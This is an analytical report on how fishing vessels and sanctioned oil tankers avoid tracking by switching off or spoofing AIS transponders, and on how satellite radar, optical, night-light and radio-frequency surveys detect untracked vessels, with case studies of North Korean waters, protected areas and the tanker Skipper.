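| Trawlers | 3.5–5.0% | 15,000–22,800 | 7,913 |
| Drifting longlines | 2.0–4.6% | 32,800–83,200 | 18,641 |
| Other gear | 2.0–4.0% | 7,400–16,400 | 4,173 |
| Spain | 6.5–13.8% | 10,100–23,900 | 4,100 |
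| United States | 4.7–8.3% | 8,300–16,800 | 3,543 |
| Taiwan | 3.8–6.3% | 23,200–43,900 | 12,867 |
| China | 3.0–5.4% | 23,500–45,400 | 15,624 |
| Other flags | 2.5–5.0% | 35,800–76,700 | 19,234 |

(Longliners set long lines of baited hooks, jiggers catch squid on lures, and purse seiners close a net around a whole school.)

China's fleet has the most hidden days, mainly because it is so large. The hidden share of its activity is slightly below the world average, and the shares for the Spanish and United States fleets are larger. The pattern also partly reflects who carries AIS, since vessels from richer countries are more likely to have a transponder to switch off. The four named flags account for about 63% of the hidden time and the four main gear types for about 92%. The article's text gives 82% and 96%, but its table does not support those figures.

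Four areas accounted for about 40% of the lost hours: the sea just outside Argentina's waters (16%), the Northwest Pacific (13%), the waters next to West African zones (8%) and those near Alaska (3%). Fisheries researchers already associated the first three with illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing.

### Why crews switch off

Welch and colleagues had no testimony from crews, so they looked for motives in where the switch-offs occurred. They divided the sea into quarter-degree squares and compared squares that had at least one suspected switch-off with an equal number that had fishing but no switch-offs. They then trained boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to distinguish the two groups using eight variables. Four described human activity: distance to shore, to marine protected areas and to reported pirate attacks, and the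 time that refrigerated cargo ships spent loitering nearby. The other four described the water, including its temperature and chlorophyll, a sign of the plankton that feeds fish.

The models did fairly well. Given one square with switch-offs and one without, they would rank the first higher about 83% of the time. On average they explained about a third of the variation, which means much of the pattern has some other cause.

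The presence of loitering cargo ships was the strongest predictor of switch-offs in the model that covered all gear types, with a relative importance of 49%. That figure is the variable's share of the model's predictive power, not the share of switch-offs that hid a meeting with a cargo ship. Loitering is a proxy for transshipment, the transfer of catch at sea, which saves a fishing boat the trip to port but can mix illegal catch with legal catch. The link was especially clear for squid jiggers. More than half of their switch-offs happened close enough to a loitering cargo ship for a transfer to have taken place.

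In one case, the team could observe a transfer made while a fishing vessel's main transponder was off. The vessel had left another transponder broadcasting on its fishing gear, probably fitted so that the crew wouldn't lose the gear. This second signal showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship, and the flag state confirmed a transshipment. Both vessels were authorised to do this, so the best-documented transfer during a switch-off was, as far as anyone knows, lawful.

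A coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which usually extends 200 nautical miles from shore. Switch-offs by longliners peaked at or just beyond that distance, and more than 96% of the switch-offs next to a zone were next to a foreign one. Fleets may gather at these boundaries because many good fishing grounds lie just outside them, so the team compared the share of switch-offs with the share of fishing. Off Argentina, Russia and Peru, there were more switch-offs than the amount of fishing would predict. Switch-offs were also twice as likely as fishing to occur in or beside zones that two countries claim, such as the waters around the Kuril Islands.

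Other results suggest lawful motives. Chlorophyll was the strongest variable for trawlers, at 50%, and switch-offs clustered in richer water than fishing in general did. This is consistent with skippers hiding good fishing spots from competitors. Trawler skippers have particular reason to do so because they work on continental shelves, where the fleet is crowded into a small area. For tuna purse seiners, the strongest variable was piracy, at 22%, and many switch-offs occurred near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. IMO's guidelines allow a master to switch off the transponder because of piracy.

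These motives are hard to distinguish where their causes overlap. Off Argentina, for example, rich squid grounds, a foreign boundary and waiting cargo ships are all in roughly the same place. A regression on map squares can show that switch-offs are correlated with all three, but not which one motivated a given skipper.

### Alaska and Argentina

The Alaskan hot spot lies in some of the most intensively managed waters in the world. It comes from American trawlers that US authorities can still follow by VMS, which the crews cannot legally turn off. Welch and colleagues infer that the crews were hiding good fishing grounds from one another. The inference is sensible, since a crew that wanted to deceive the regulator would gain little by switching off AIS and leaving VMS on.

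The *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times next to Argentina's zone before the Argentine coastguard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone. The Chinese vessel *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668* switched its AIS off twice on the high seas nearby, and the coastguard eventually caught it for the same offence. Argentina probably had no VMS positions for either boat.

The two cases show that some crews switch off their transponders before fishing illegally. They cannot show how many do, because the team chose them from vessels that a coastguard had already caught. The offence was fishing in Argentine waters, and the case against each vessel did not depend on its transponder being off.

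A trawler off Alaska and a squid boat off Argentina can look much the same in AIS data alone. The difference is whether a responsible authority can still see the boat, which AIS data doesn't show. Switching off the transponder is usually not an offence in itself, as Tyler Clavelle, one of the paper's authors, explained in Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*.

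### What the tests leave out

The limits that make the count more reliable also exclude a large area of sea, including all waters within 50 nautical miles of shore. Most marine protected areas lie in those waters, as Clavelle acknowledged, so the data can help only with the large offshore ones. The 12-hour minimum excludes shorter gaps, but a boat that is silent for 11 hours can travel 88 nautical miles at eight knots, enough to cross a boundary, fish for a few hours and return. The count also misses crews that switch off in areas of poor reception and small boats whose weak transmitters never produced 14 positions in half a day. It omits vessels that carry no AIS and boats that keep transmitting false positions.

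In *Identification of suspicious behaviour through anomalies in the tracking data* (2022), Rodríguez, Irigoien and colleagues included the coastal waters that Welch's team left out. In AIS data from 2014 they found about 770,000 silences of more than 24 hours, the great majority within 100 km of land. To identify the unusual ones, they randomly reassigned each vessel's silences among the places it had visited, giving more to places with more recorded positions, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 22% of the silences were in places where a vessel went quiet far more often than expected by chance.

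Some of these clusters followed the edges of protected areas west of Scotland and off the northeastern United States, which the team interpreted as signs of illegal fishing. Others involved vessels in their own national waters, notably those of China and Italy, where the team again suggested that crews were keeping good fishing grounds secret. But the shuffling assumes that every recorded position is equally likely to come before a silence. Poor reception in one patch of sea would break that assumption and produce an excess of silences there even if no one switched off a transponder. The 22% therefore measures how unevenly silences are spread, and only loosely measures disabling.

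*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that AIS gaps of all kinds hid 6% to 19% of fishing vessel activity in that region from 2017 to 2022. Intentional disabling caused only 11% to 16% of that missing activity, and most of the rest came from technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. The four tests are likely to miss many switch-offs, so the deliberate share may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to account for most of the missing activity.

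The same study shows that transponder gaps and low catch reports, neither very persuasive alone, can be stronger evidence together. The team compared where boats had gone silent in shark habitat with the shark catches governments had reported there. The two generally rose and fell together, except in seven areas where boats were silent for many hours but few sharks were reported. Mexican vessels accounted for 90% of the hidden overlap with shark habitat in these areas, yet Mexico had reported catching four sharks there, along with plenty of tuna and billfish. The team estimated that 30,000 to 48,000 sharks might be missing from the reports, but warned that this was probably too high because some of the silent boats may have been travelling or transferring catch.

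### Predicting the next message

A 12-hour minimum is tolerable for research but too slow for a coastguard that wants to send a patrol boat. Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance*, tried to detect shutdowns within minutes. They had about four billion messages that Norwegian satellites collected in 2020 from ships of all kinds, but they knew of no shared data set with deliberate shutdowns labelled. So they trained a model to predict from a ship's last 25 messages whether a satellite would receive another in the next ten minutes, which they could check against the recorded messages without any labels.

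The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, applied here to a sequence of positions and time intervals. The system raises an alert when the model predicts a message and none comes, but not when the model predicts silence, perhaps because no satellite is due overhead. This serves the same purpose as Welch's reception map and 12-hour rule combined, but for one ship at one moment. An older method by Ford and colleagues also judged a silence against how often satellites were receiving messages from other vessels nearby, but its confidence built up slowly, so it was better suited to analysis after the event.

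The model correctly predicted whether a message would be received between 99.5% and 99.8% of the time. Bernabé and colleagues note that this does not measure how well the system detects shutdowns. In 2.25 million cases no message arrived, and in 8,868 of those the model had predicted one. Each of the 8,868 could be a deliberate shutdown, a broken transponder or a model error, and the team could not tell how many were of each kind.

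One cluster among the alerts looked convincing. About 50 fishing vessels had repeatedly gone silent beside Argentina's zone, each between 10 and 20 times in the year and sometimes for days, and had anchored at Montevideo before and after. The campaign group Oceana had described the same behaviour in 2021. The method and satellites differed from Welch's but led to the same stretch of sea, which is encouraging. However, this agreement covers only the one place where analysts already expected switch-offs.

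A weakness of self-supervised training is that the training data contain real shutdowns, which the model learns to treat as ordinary silences. If a fleet always switched off at the same place, the model could learn to predict silence there and stop raising alerts. No model can detect shutdowns immediately, because the Norwegian satellites pass their data to a ground station once per orbit, so a message can be up to 96 minutes old before anyone analyses it.

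Other researchers assume that a vessel has switched off its transponder and try to work out where it went. In *Sea-cret Agents*, Bavikadi, Shakarian and colleagues (2025) learn rules about vessel behaviour from past tracks and use them to infer which areas would best explain what analysts observed. They report finding nearly all the hidden vessels in their tests while searching a smaller area of sea than machine-learning methods needed. This would help a patrol aircraft decide where to look, but it doesn't establish whether the crew switched off the transponder or why.

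### Counts since 2019

Global Fishing Watch has since extended the data to 2025. Its *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* (2026) gives yearly figures for each vessel instead of a new world total. It separately lists suspected disabling, unexplained gaps (transmission gaps of over six hours that fail the tests for disabling), and cases where two vessels seem to be using one identity. These are among 11 risk indicators, which also include meetings with blacklisted vessels, so a user can check whether a vessel that stopped transmitting has been flagged for anything else.

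Comparing these figures with 2017–2019 is risky. The number of publicly tracked fishing vessels rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to over 110,000 in 2024, most of them on AIS (Kroodsma, Bantock and colleagues, 2025, *Public vessel tracking in global fisheries*), so there are more transponders to switch off. Satellite reception has also improved considerably, yet Global Fishing Watch has not updated its reception map beyond 2020. With better reception, more boats reach 14 positions in 12 hours, and more of their gaps can qualify as suspected switch-offs. The count could therefore rise even if crews behaved as before.

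A more recent study of Spain, Oceana (2025), used Global Fishing Watch data to identify 464 Spanish fishing vessels that repeatedly went silent in 2024, for a total of 132,420 hours. One was silent for more than 2,000 hours. Welch's figures imply 80,000 to 191,000 hours a year for Spain, a range that includes Oceana's total. The comparison is weak evidence about the trend, because Oceana's count includes busy waters around Spain, Portugal and France and covers only repeat cases.

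The Spanish switch-offs matter more for their legal status than for their number. Spanish vessels over 15 metres must keep AIS on unless safety justifies a shutdown, and since 2024 their captains have had to notify the authorities beforehand. A long switch-off without notice or a safety reason is therefore an infringement for a Spanish boat, whatever it was doing at the time, but may be legal for a boat under another flag. Spain penalised 25 vessels in 2023 after an earlier Oceana investigation, and Oceana reported another 50 to the government in December 2025. Oceana says very few switch-offs by EU fishing vessels have led to penalties.

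## Vessels that never appear: North Korean waters and satellite radar surveys

When a vessel stops transmitting AIS, analysts know its identity and last position. Under the tests that Welch and colleagues used, they also know that its equipment was working in the hours before the gap. A vessel that never transmits provides none of this information and shows no change in behaviour, so the methods for judging gaps cannot be applied to it.

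To find such vessels, analysts need a sensor that works without the crew's help. *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* classes AIS, LRIT and VMS as cooperative systems, because the vessel reports its own position. Non-cooperative sensors, such as radar and cameras on satellites, detect the vessel directly. Analysts compare these detections with AIS tracks for the same moment, and a detection that matches no track is an untracked vessel. It may never have carried AIS, or it may be in a gap between AIS signals, and a single image can't show which. An image may also show empty water where AIS puts a ship, which is how analysts exposed a false position from the tanker *Skipper*.

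### Chinese vessels in North Korean waters

*Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park, Lee et al., 2020), one of the best-known studies of this kind, covers the squid grounds between the Koreas, Japan and Russia. After North Korea tested ballistic missiles in 2017, the UN Security Council adopted sanctions that ruled out foreign fishing in North Korean waters from that September. The South Korean Coast Guard still saw hundreds of vessels cross into them. Park, Lee and colleagues set out to count the fleet using four kinds of satellite data.

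AIS gave identities and detailed tracks, but only for the minority of vessels that used it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it can find large metal vessels at night and through cloud. But its coverage was patchy, and the European Sentinel-1 satellites, one of the main radar sources, covered less than half of the study area. The night-time sensor VIIRS covers the whole world daily and picks up bright lights, though not through cloud. Optical images from the company Planet showed the type of vessel, but only in clear weather.

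Most of the foreign vessels were pair trawlers, which pull a net between two boats and form a distinctive pattern. The team obtained 22 days of optical images with a resolution of 3 metres and trained a neural network to find the pairs. To confirm the vessel type, it then had Planet take sharper images of the fleet, with a resolution of 0.72 metres. As a separate check, the team used radar to count vessels within 535 metres of one another.

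The second group consisted of lighting vessels, 55 to 60 metres long, which carry up to 700 bulbs to attract squid. They are much brighter than the other fleets in the area, so the team could pick them out in the VIIRS data.

| Vessels of Chinese origin in North Korean waters | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair trawlers, at least | 796 | 588 |
| Lighting vessels, at least | 108 | 130 |
| Estimated fishing days | 91,400 | 67,300 |
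| Estimated squid catch (tonnes) | 101,300 | 62,800 |
| Estimated value of the catch | $275 million | $171 million |

The team needed several sensors, as data from 24 October 2017 show. A radar satellite passed over the area that day, and VIIRS observed it two hours later. Only the radar detected the Chinese pair trawlers, and only VIIRS detected the lights of the small wooden North Korean squid boats, so an analyst with just one of the two sensors would have missed a whole fleet.

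Park and colleagues matched AIS signals from the few trawlers that transmitted, 140 in all, to the optical images and traced their tracks back to Chinese ports and fishing grounds. It is fairly safe to infer that the majority, which did not transmit, also came from China, because they were the same type of vessel in the same fleet and South Korean inspections also indicated a Chinese origin.

The activity estimates can also be checked against the Coast Guard's independent counts of crossing vessels. The estimated fishing days come to 70% of what those counts would imply for 2017 and 91% for 2018. The catch is much less certain because nobody weighed it. The team assumed that these vessels caught about as much per day as smaller boats in nearby waters, or roughly a tonne of squid per vessel. If that is right, the fleet took about as much squid as Japan and South Korea combined.

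Park and colleagues call the fleet illegal because its fishing involved a breach of domestic or international law whether or not it was approved. A Chinese vessel needs its own government's approval to fish in foreign waters, and North Korea controls fishing in its zone, so any vessel without both approvals was fishing illegally. If either government had approved the fishing, that government was violating the sanctions. China denied violating them and said it supported them. The team could therefore reach its conclusion without seeing any vessel's papers or relying on the missing AIS signals.

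The larger trawlers seem to have pushed North Korea's own fishermen into Russian waters. The team estimates that about 3,000 small North Korean boats fished there in 2018, although Russia had authorised fewer than 100 since 2014. The boats were badly equipped for the distance, and 505 washed ashore in Japan between 2014 and 2018, many after crew members had died.

Park says in *No longer a secret* that activity in 2019 was similar to earlier years, then fell sharply in 2020. Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis* attributes the fall to both satellite monitoring and the pandemic. The effect of the monitoring is hard to separate out because the satellite study was published in July 2020, when the pandemic was already disrupting fishing.

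### A radar survey of the world's coasts

Park's team knew which fleet it was looking for. For the broader survey in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues searched coastal waters worldwide using Sentinel-1 images from 2017 to 2021. The images cover just over 15% of the ocean, but that area contains more than 75% of industrial activity at sea.

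The first step was to find the vessels. Flat water returns little of the radar signal in the band the team used, while a ship returns a lot. The software compared each pixel with a ring of sea around it and flagged the pixel if

x > μ + nσ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding sea, and n is a threshold. The team set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, so as to catch about 60% of vessels 15 to 20 metres long. Rough water makes the background brighter and can hide a small boat. A neural network then checked each flagged object and estimated its length.

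The team measured how many vessels the radar missed by checking it against vessels that had reported an AIS position within two minutes of an image. The radar detected more than 95% of those over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The detection rate dropped steeply below 25 metres, and the survey missed most boats under 15 metres. It also detected a smaller share of vessels that were less than a kilometre apart, so it may have undercounted pair trawlers in particular.

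Rocks, sea ice and oil platforms can look like ships on radar. Road traffic also causes false detections, because this kind of radar misplaces moving objects. A car travelling along the coast at more than 100 km/h can appear on the water, over a kilometre from the road. The team removed these positions, about 1% of all detections, and estimated that no more than about 2% of the remaining detections were false.

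The second step, matching detections to AIS tracks, is harder, because a ship rarely transmits at the exact moment of the image. Suppose a ship reports one position four minutes before the image and another six minutes after it. It could have been at any of several places in between, and there may be three radar detections nearby. Paolo and colleagues used a year of AIS data to build 1,296 maps of where a vessel is likely to be a given time before or after a report, for different vessel types and speeds. They combined the maps for the two reports and scored each possible match:

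score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here p is the value of the combined map at the detection, L_detect is the chance that the radar would have detected that ship, and L_match reflects how well the ship's known length agrees with the length estimated from the image. L_match makes the software very unlikely to match a 20-metre boat with the echo of a 200-metre tanker. The software accepted the best match, removed that ship and that detection from the list, and repeated the process.

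The team also had to set a minimum score for accepting a match. A high minimum would misclassify many tracked ships as untracked. From the AIS data, the team calculated that the radar should have detected ships with AIS 17 million times, and it chose the minimum that produced 17 million matches. This keeps the worldwide total about right, but only because wrong matches and missed ones can cancel out. A claim about one unmatched vessel is therefore weaker than a claim about the share of vessels that are unmatched. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) warns against calling an unmatched radar detection a dark vessel unless the matching policy is documented. It adds that estimating a position between two AIS reports can mislead for suspicious vessels.

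The last step was to separate fishing vessels from the rest. A radar image with a resolution of about 20 metres reveals little about a vessel's type, so a second neural network classified each vessel using its length and 11 maps of the surrounding area, including depth, water temperature, distance from port and other traffic. On vessels whose type was known from AIS, it was right 90.5% of the time. It is probably less reliable in places such as Southeast Asia, where so few vessels transmit AIS that it had little local data to learn from.

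The survey found about 63,300 vessels at any given moment, of which 42% to 49% were fishing vessels. Of the industrial fishing vessels, 72% to 76% were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. The team got these ranges by varying the mix of fishing and other vessels it assumed when calibrating the classifier. The ranges don't account for matching errors or for boats too small to detect. Smaller boats are less likely to carry AIS, so the untracked share of the whole fishing fleet is probably higher.

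Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing activity in AIS data alone, but Asia accounted for 70% of the fishing vessels detected by radar. In the Mediterranean, AIS shows more than ten times as many fishing hours in European waters as in African waters, while radar found fairly similar numbers of vessels on the two sides.

The survey also found a concentration of untracked vessels off western Korea that was larger than the one Park's team had studied in the east. From 2017 to 2019 this was the densest fishing area in the world, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. The number of vessels peaked each May, when China suspends fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. The timing suggests that Chinese boats moved there for the closed season, though radar can't establish their nationality.

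### Untracked vessels with no duty to transmit

A fishing vessel without AIS may be operating legally, so the 72% to 76% is not a rate of illegal fishing. Each flag state sets the AIS rules for its own fishing vessels, and the rules vary with a vessel's size and activity. The EU, for example, requires AIS only on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* puts the world's marine fishing fleet at about 3.5 million vessels in 2022, of which only 64,000 were longer than 24 metres and around half a million were between 12 and 24 metres. For many of the vessels that are barely large enough for radar to detect, the duty to carry AIS therefore depends on the flag.

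Park and colleagues note that many untracked vessels operate legally and report to their own governments by VMS. Others may be broadcasting AIS signals that no one receives. Most of the untracked cargo and energy vessels in Asia were in areas of poor satellite reception, and some governments restrict data from onshore receivers.

Some evidence suggests that vessels without AIS break the law more often. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* reports that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on an illegal-fishing list broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021, though some of them may no longer have been fishing. The same paper cites a review of about 200 vessels with reported cases of forced labour, of which about a quarter broadcast AIS. This is roughly the share that Paolo and colleagues found among industrial fishing vessels in general. A fair comparison would need vessels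 of similar size and range, since AIS is much more common far from shore.

An analyst needs to know a vessel's type, size and flag to judge whether it should be transmitting. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates type and size from satellite images, so that software can check whether the transponder should be on before it looks for a matching signal. Gross tonnage is difficult to infer from above because it measures volume. The images don't show the flag, and whether a fishing vessel should be transmitting often depends on it.

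### Two studies of protected areas

In July 2025 the journal *Science* published two studies of industrial fishing in marine protected areas that used much the same radar data and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67% of the vessel detections matched no AIS track. Jennifer Raynor's team found little or no fishing in the areas it studied, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

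The difference arises mainly because areas called "protected" have very different rules. Raynor's team included only areas where the law bans industrial fishing. It used AIS to examine 1,380 of them and radar to examine the 455 with the most frequent images. Seguin's team took a much broader sample, 6,021 areas according to Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*. Many of these allow fishing, so a trawler detected inside one may be there legally.

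The studies also emphasise different measures. Raynor, in *We tracked illegal fishing in marine protected areas*, gives an average of about five fishing vessels per 100,000 square kilometres where fishing is banned, compared with 42 in unprotected coastal waters. Seguin's 47% is the share of areas with at least one detection. Raynor's areas look worse on that measure, because three-quarters of the 455 had at least one fishing vessel in five years of images. A large area with frequent images will eventually show a boat even if boats are rare there, so density is the better measure for comparing areas.

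The number of images also affects one of Raynor's own results. When the team expanded its radar sample to 638 areas by including any with at least one image, the share with no detections rose from 25% to 42%. The university presents this as further support for the finding, but by these figures about 84% of the added areas had no detections, as would be expected in places with few images, whether or not boats visit them.

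Both studies found that AIS misses most of the fishing vessels in strictly protected areas. Almost 90% of Raynor's radar detections were missing from the AIS data, as were 80% of those in the strictest category of Seguin's sample. These percentages are based on small numbers of detections. The untracked share is high partly because crews that fish illegally have a reason to stay off AIS, while law-abiding vessels that broadcast it mostly keep out. False radar detections also make up a larger proportion of the total where real vessels are scarce.

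Neither study shows that the bans themselves keep boats away. Raynor acknowledges that the team could not tell whether a ban worked because of enforcement or because the area had little fishing to begin with. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness explained the presence of fishing vessels better than its management category did. In *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, Seguin and Mouillot suggest the explanation is that governments often place protected areas where there is already little fishing, because this makes international targets easier to meet.

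A vessel detected by radar might be passing through rather than fishing. Seguin and Mouillot report that areas with more radar detections also had more fishing hours according to AIS. This supports using detections to estimate fishing across an area, but it doesn't show that any particular vessel was fishing.

### What each sensor sees and misses

The figures below come from Park, Paolo and Grimm, and from Global Fishing Watch's current work. The radio-frequency row describes satellites that locate ships by the signals from their communication and navigation equipment. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) tried to match these signals to AIS tracks in *Pairing AIS with RF*.

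| Sensor | Sees | Misses | Confuses | Time between passes | Smallest vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (Sentinel-1) | Metal vessels, day or night, through cloud | Most small or wooden boats; most of the high seas | Ships with rocks, ice, platforms and road traffic | About 6 days with two satellites, 12 with one | About 15 m; reliable above 50 m |
| Optical | Shape and type of vessel | Anything under cloud or in darkness | Similar vessel types in coarse images | 5 days for Sentinel-2; 1–3 weeks for Planet's coastal images | Depends on resolution, from 10 m down to 0.72 m |
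| Night lights (VIIRS) | Boats that fish with bright lights | Vessels with dim lights; anything under cloud | Fleets with lamps of similar brightness | 1 day | Depends on the lamps; includes wooden boats of 10–20 m |
| Radio frequency | Ships that emit signals, day or night, in any weather | Ships that emit nothing | Ships close together; several signals from one ship | About 3 hours | Depends on the equipment aboard |

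The time between satellite passes limits what a single sensor can detect. If radar images are taken six days apart, a trawler can enter a closed area, fish for several days and leave without appearing in any of them. Researchers can correct for these gaps when they estimate average activity, but the correction doesn't help a patrol find a particular boat.

Radio-frequency satellites return much sooner, and a crew that has switched off AIS may still be using its radar or radio. But the signals don't identify the ship, and the positions are accurate only to about a kilometre. Grimm and colleagues had no access to commercial data, so they made artificial detections by taking the AIS positions of cargo ships off the US coast and shifting them by about a kilometre on average. When several ships could have produced a detection, a simple rule based on closeness in space and time picked the right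 one about 90% of the time. A more elaborate statistical model was right 86% of the time. Real detections would be harder to match, because the team had split tracks at every gap longer than about nine minutes, which removed long silences from the test, and had assumed the accuracy that satellites achieve in good conditions. An error rate of one in ten is too high for accusing a particular ship, though it may be acceptable for deciding where to send a patrol aircraft.

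Optical imagery has improved coverage of small boats the most. Global Fishing Watch added Sentinel-2 images to its platform in 2025, which roughly tripled its capacity to detect vessels and revealed boats that radar had missed, according to its *In landmark year for ocean transparency*. The group now also uses Planet's images to map small-scale fishing, which accounts for about a third of the world's catch, according to its *A Research Roadmap* (2026). Some estimates put the small-scale fleet at more than two million boats, and few of them appear in any tracking system.

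Global Fishing Watch is also training models to recognise individual ships by their appearance, using methods similar to facial recognition. It hopes to use them to identify tankers that carry oil with their transponders off. If the models work, an analyst could match an untracked vessel to a name and an earlier AIS track, and find out when it stopped transmitting.

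## The tanker Skipper and false positions in the sanctioned oil trade

US forces seized the oil tanker *Skipper* near Venezuela on 10 December 2025, after its AIS transponder had placed it off Guyana for weeks. Satellite images showed empty water at a position it had reported, which helped analysts work out what it was doing that year. The *Skipper* had carried oil from Iran and Venezuela, whose exports the United States restricts through sanctions. Analysts count it as part of the shadow fleet, a loose group of mostly old tankers with obscure owners that carry sanctioned oil.

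### What the Skipper reported and where it was

The US Treasury sanctioned the *Skipper*, a 333-metre tanker, in November 2022 under its earlier name, *Adisa*, for an alleged role in smuggling oil for Iran's Revolutionary Guard and the Lebanese group Hezbollah (Goodman and Biesecker, 2025, *Seizure of rogue oil tanker off Venezuela signals new U.S. crackdown*). SkyTruth, a nonprofit that monitors the environment from space, compares the ship's 2025 track with satellite images in *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026).

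| Dates in 2025 | Position on AIS | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July, 16:34–17:07 UTC | Circling at an oil terminal near Bidkhun, Iran | The pattern fits GNSS interference by an outsider |
| 5–9 July | North-western Persian Gulf, near Iraq | Radar shows empty water at the reported position on 6 July; the tanker appears at Kharg Island, Iran, on 8 July |
| Later voyage to China and back | Along the route | Satellite images agree with AIS |
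| 27 October–8 December | Adrift off Guyana | Images show the tanker elsewhere, including at Venezuela's José oil terminal on 18 November |

The July track ran to Iraq's Basra Oil Terminal, but the terminal's logs contain no trace of the ship, according to Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela*. A buyer who checked only AIS might have mistaken Iranian crude for Iraqi. The empty radar image is strong evidence against the track, because this kind of radar rarely misses a ship as large as the *Skipper*. The image could not show where the ship actually was, but the tracking company TankerTrackers.com sighted it at Kharg Island.

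In November the *Skipper* loaded about 1.8 million barrels at José while AIS showed it drifting off Guyana. More than a dozen satellite images conflict with that signal, according to ABC News' *Satellite images suggest seized tanker 'deliberately' manipulated location data* (2025). The ship left José on 4 or 5 December. Days before the seizure, it transferred oil to the tanker *Neptune 6* near Curaçao, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025).

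Accounts of the weeks before the seizure differ. Goodman and Biesecker put the seizure about 360 nautical miles from the position the ship reported on AIS, while *What Is the Dark Fleet?*, by Windward, which sells maritime intelligence, puts the error at more than 500. Inside GNSS reports that the ship disappeared from public tracking feeds between 7 November and 10 December, but SkyTruth describes a false track for the same period. Both descriptions could be right, because tracking services use different receivers and filter messages differently.

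The *Skipper* also claimed the flag of Guyana, whose government said it had not authorised this. The false claim left the ship stateless, which made it easier for a foreign force to board. Once it was in Coast Guard custody, its transponder came back on and gave a position near St Vincent and the Grenadines.

### What officials disclosed

A US magistrate judge signed the seizure warrant on 26 November, and the Coast Guard boarded the ship on the last day the warrant was valid. The warrant relies on laws for seizing the assets of people and organisations involved in terrorism, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Unseals Warrant for Tanker Seized by Coast Guard*. False AIS reports are not among the legal grounds it lists.

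The government released the 27-page document with heavy redactions. The court allowed them after the government gave it reasons to keep details of the investigation secret, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Seizure of the M/T Skipper*. Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* reports that, in the week of the seizure, officials had not disclosed how they found the tanker.

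In February 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to hand the ship and its cargo to the government. The complaint cites false positions in 2024 and 2025 in the Persian Gulf, in the Gulf of Guinea and between Egypt and the Mediterranean, and supports its allegations with satellite pictures and tracking data, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026). It also draws on shipping documents and a confidential informant, who said that the tanker had loaded seven million barrels of Iranian crude in two years, according to Baird Maritime's *US seeks ownership of oil tanker and 1.8 million barrels*.

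These are allegations that the government has the burden of proving, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude*.

The false track may therefore have played a smaller part in the seizure than news coverage suggested. According to CSIS's *Why Did the United States Seize a Venezuelan Oil Shipment?*, US regulators had watched the *Skipper* for years and had an informant with knowledge of its cargoes. The published documents don't show whether anyone in government found the ship by noticing that its AIS position was wrong. It seems at least as likely that investigators already knew which tanker they wanted and used the false positions to support the case.

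### Why a false track can be better than silence

A crew that hides a port visit by switching off the transponder leaves a gap in the ship's track. The gap starts and ends at a known time and place, so software can flag it automatically and an insurer or buyer can ask about it later. Transmitting false positions instead avoids the gap. Windward notes that many tankers in the sanctioned trade keep "clean" AIS records that are consistent but inaccurate, which lets their operators claim to be following the rules.

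Insurance is one reason to want such a record. Samir Madani, a co-founder of TankerTrackers.com, told the *New York Times* that a group of tankers carrying about $1 billion of oil falsified their positions to keep their Western insurance, which required them to obey the sanctions. FlowingData quotes the passage.

A false track can also give the cargo a false origin, whereas switching off the transponder only hides where it was loaded. At least 14 tankers that the US Treasury sanctioned in December 2025 had broadcast fake visits to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair earlier that year, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026). The firm says operators in the region commonly use this tactic to hide loadings of Iranian cargo.

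These advantages matter mainly to a ship whose record somebody will check. A crew that only needs to avoid a pursuer for a few days may do as well by going dark. At least 16 tankers fled the Venezuelan coast during the American campaign there, according to McGill International Review's *Seen But Not Stopped*. Four used false names and positions, and the other twelve switched off their transponders.

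Analysts can seldom prove why a transponder stopped, but they can disprove a false track with one well-timed image. RNT Foundation's *Oil Tanker off Venezuela Faking Location* (2025) calls false location reports almost certainly a sign of malicious activity and says that they always violate ITU regulations. This is fair when the crew falsified the position, but too strong for every wrong position on a screen, since the crew may be a victim of GNSS interference.

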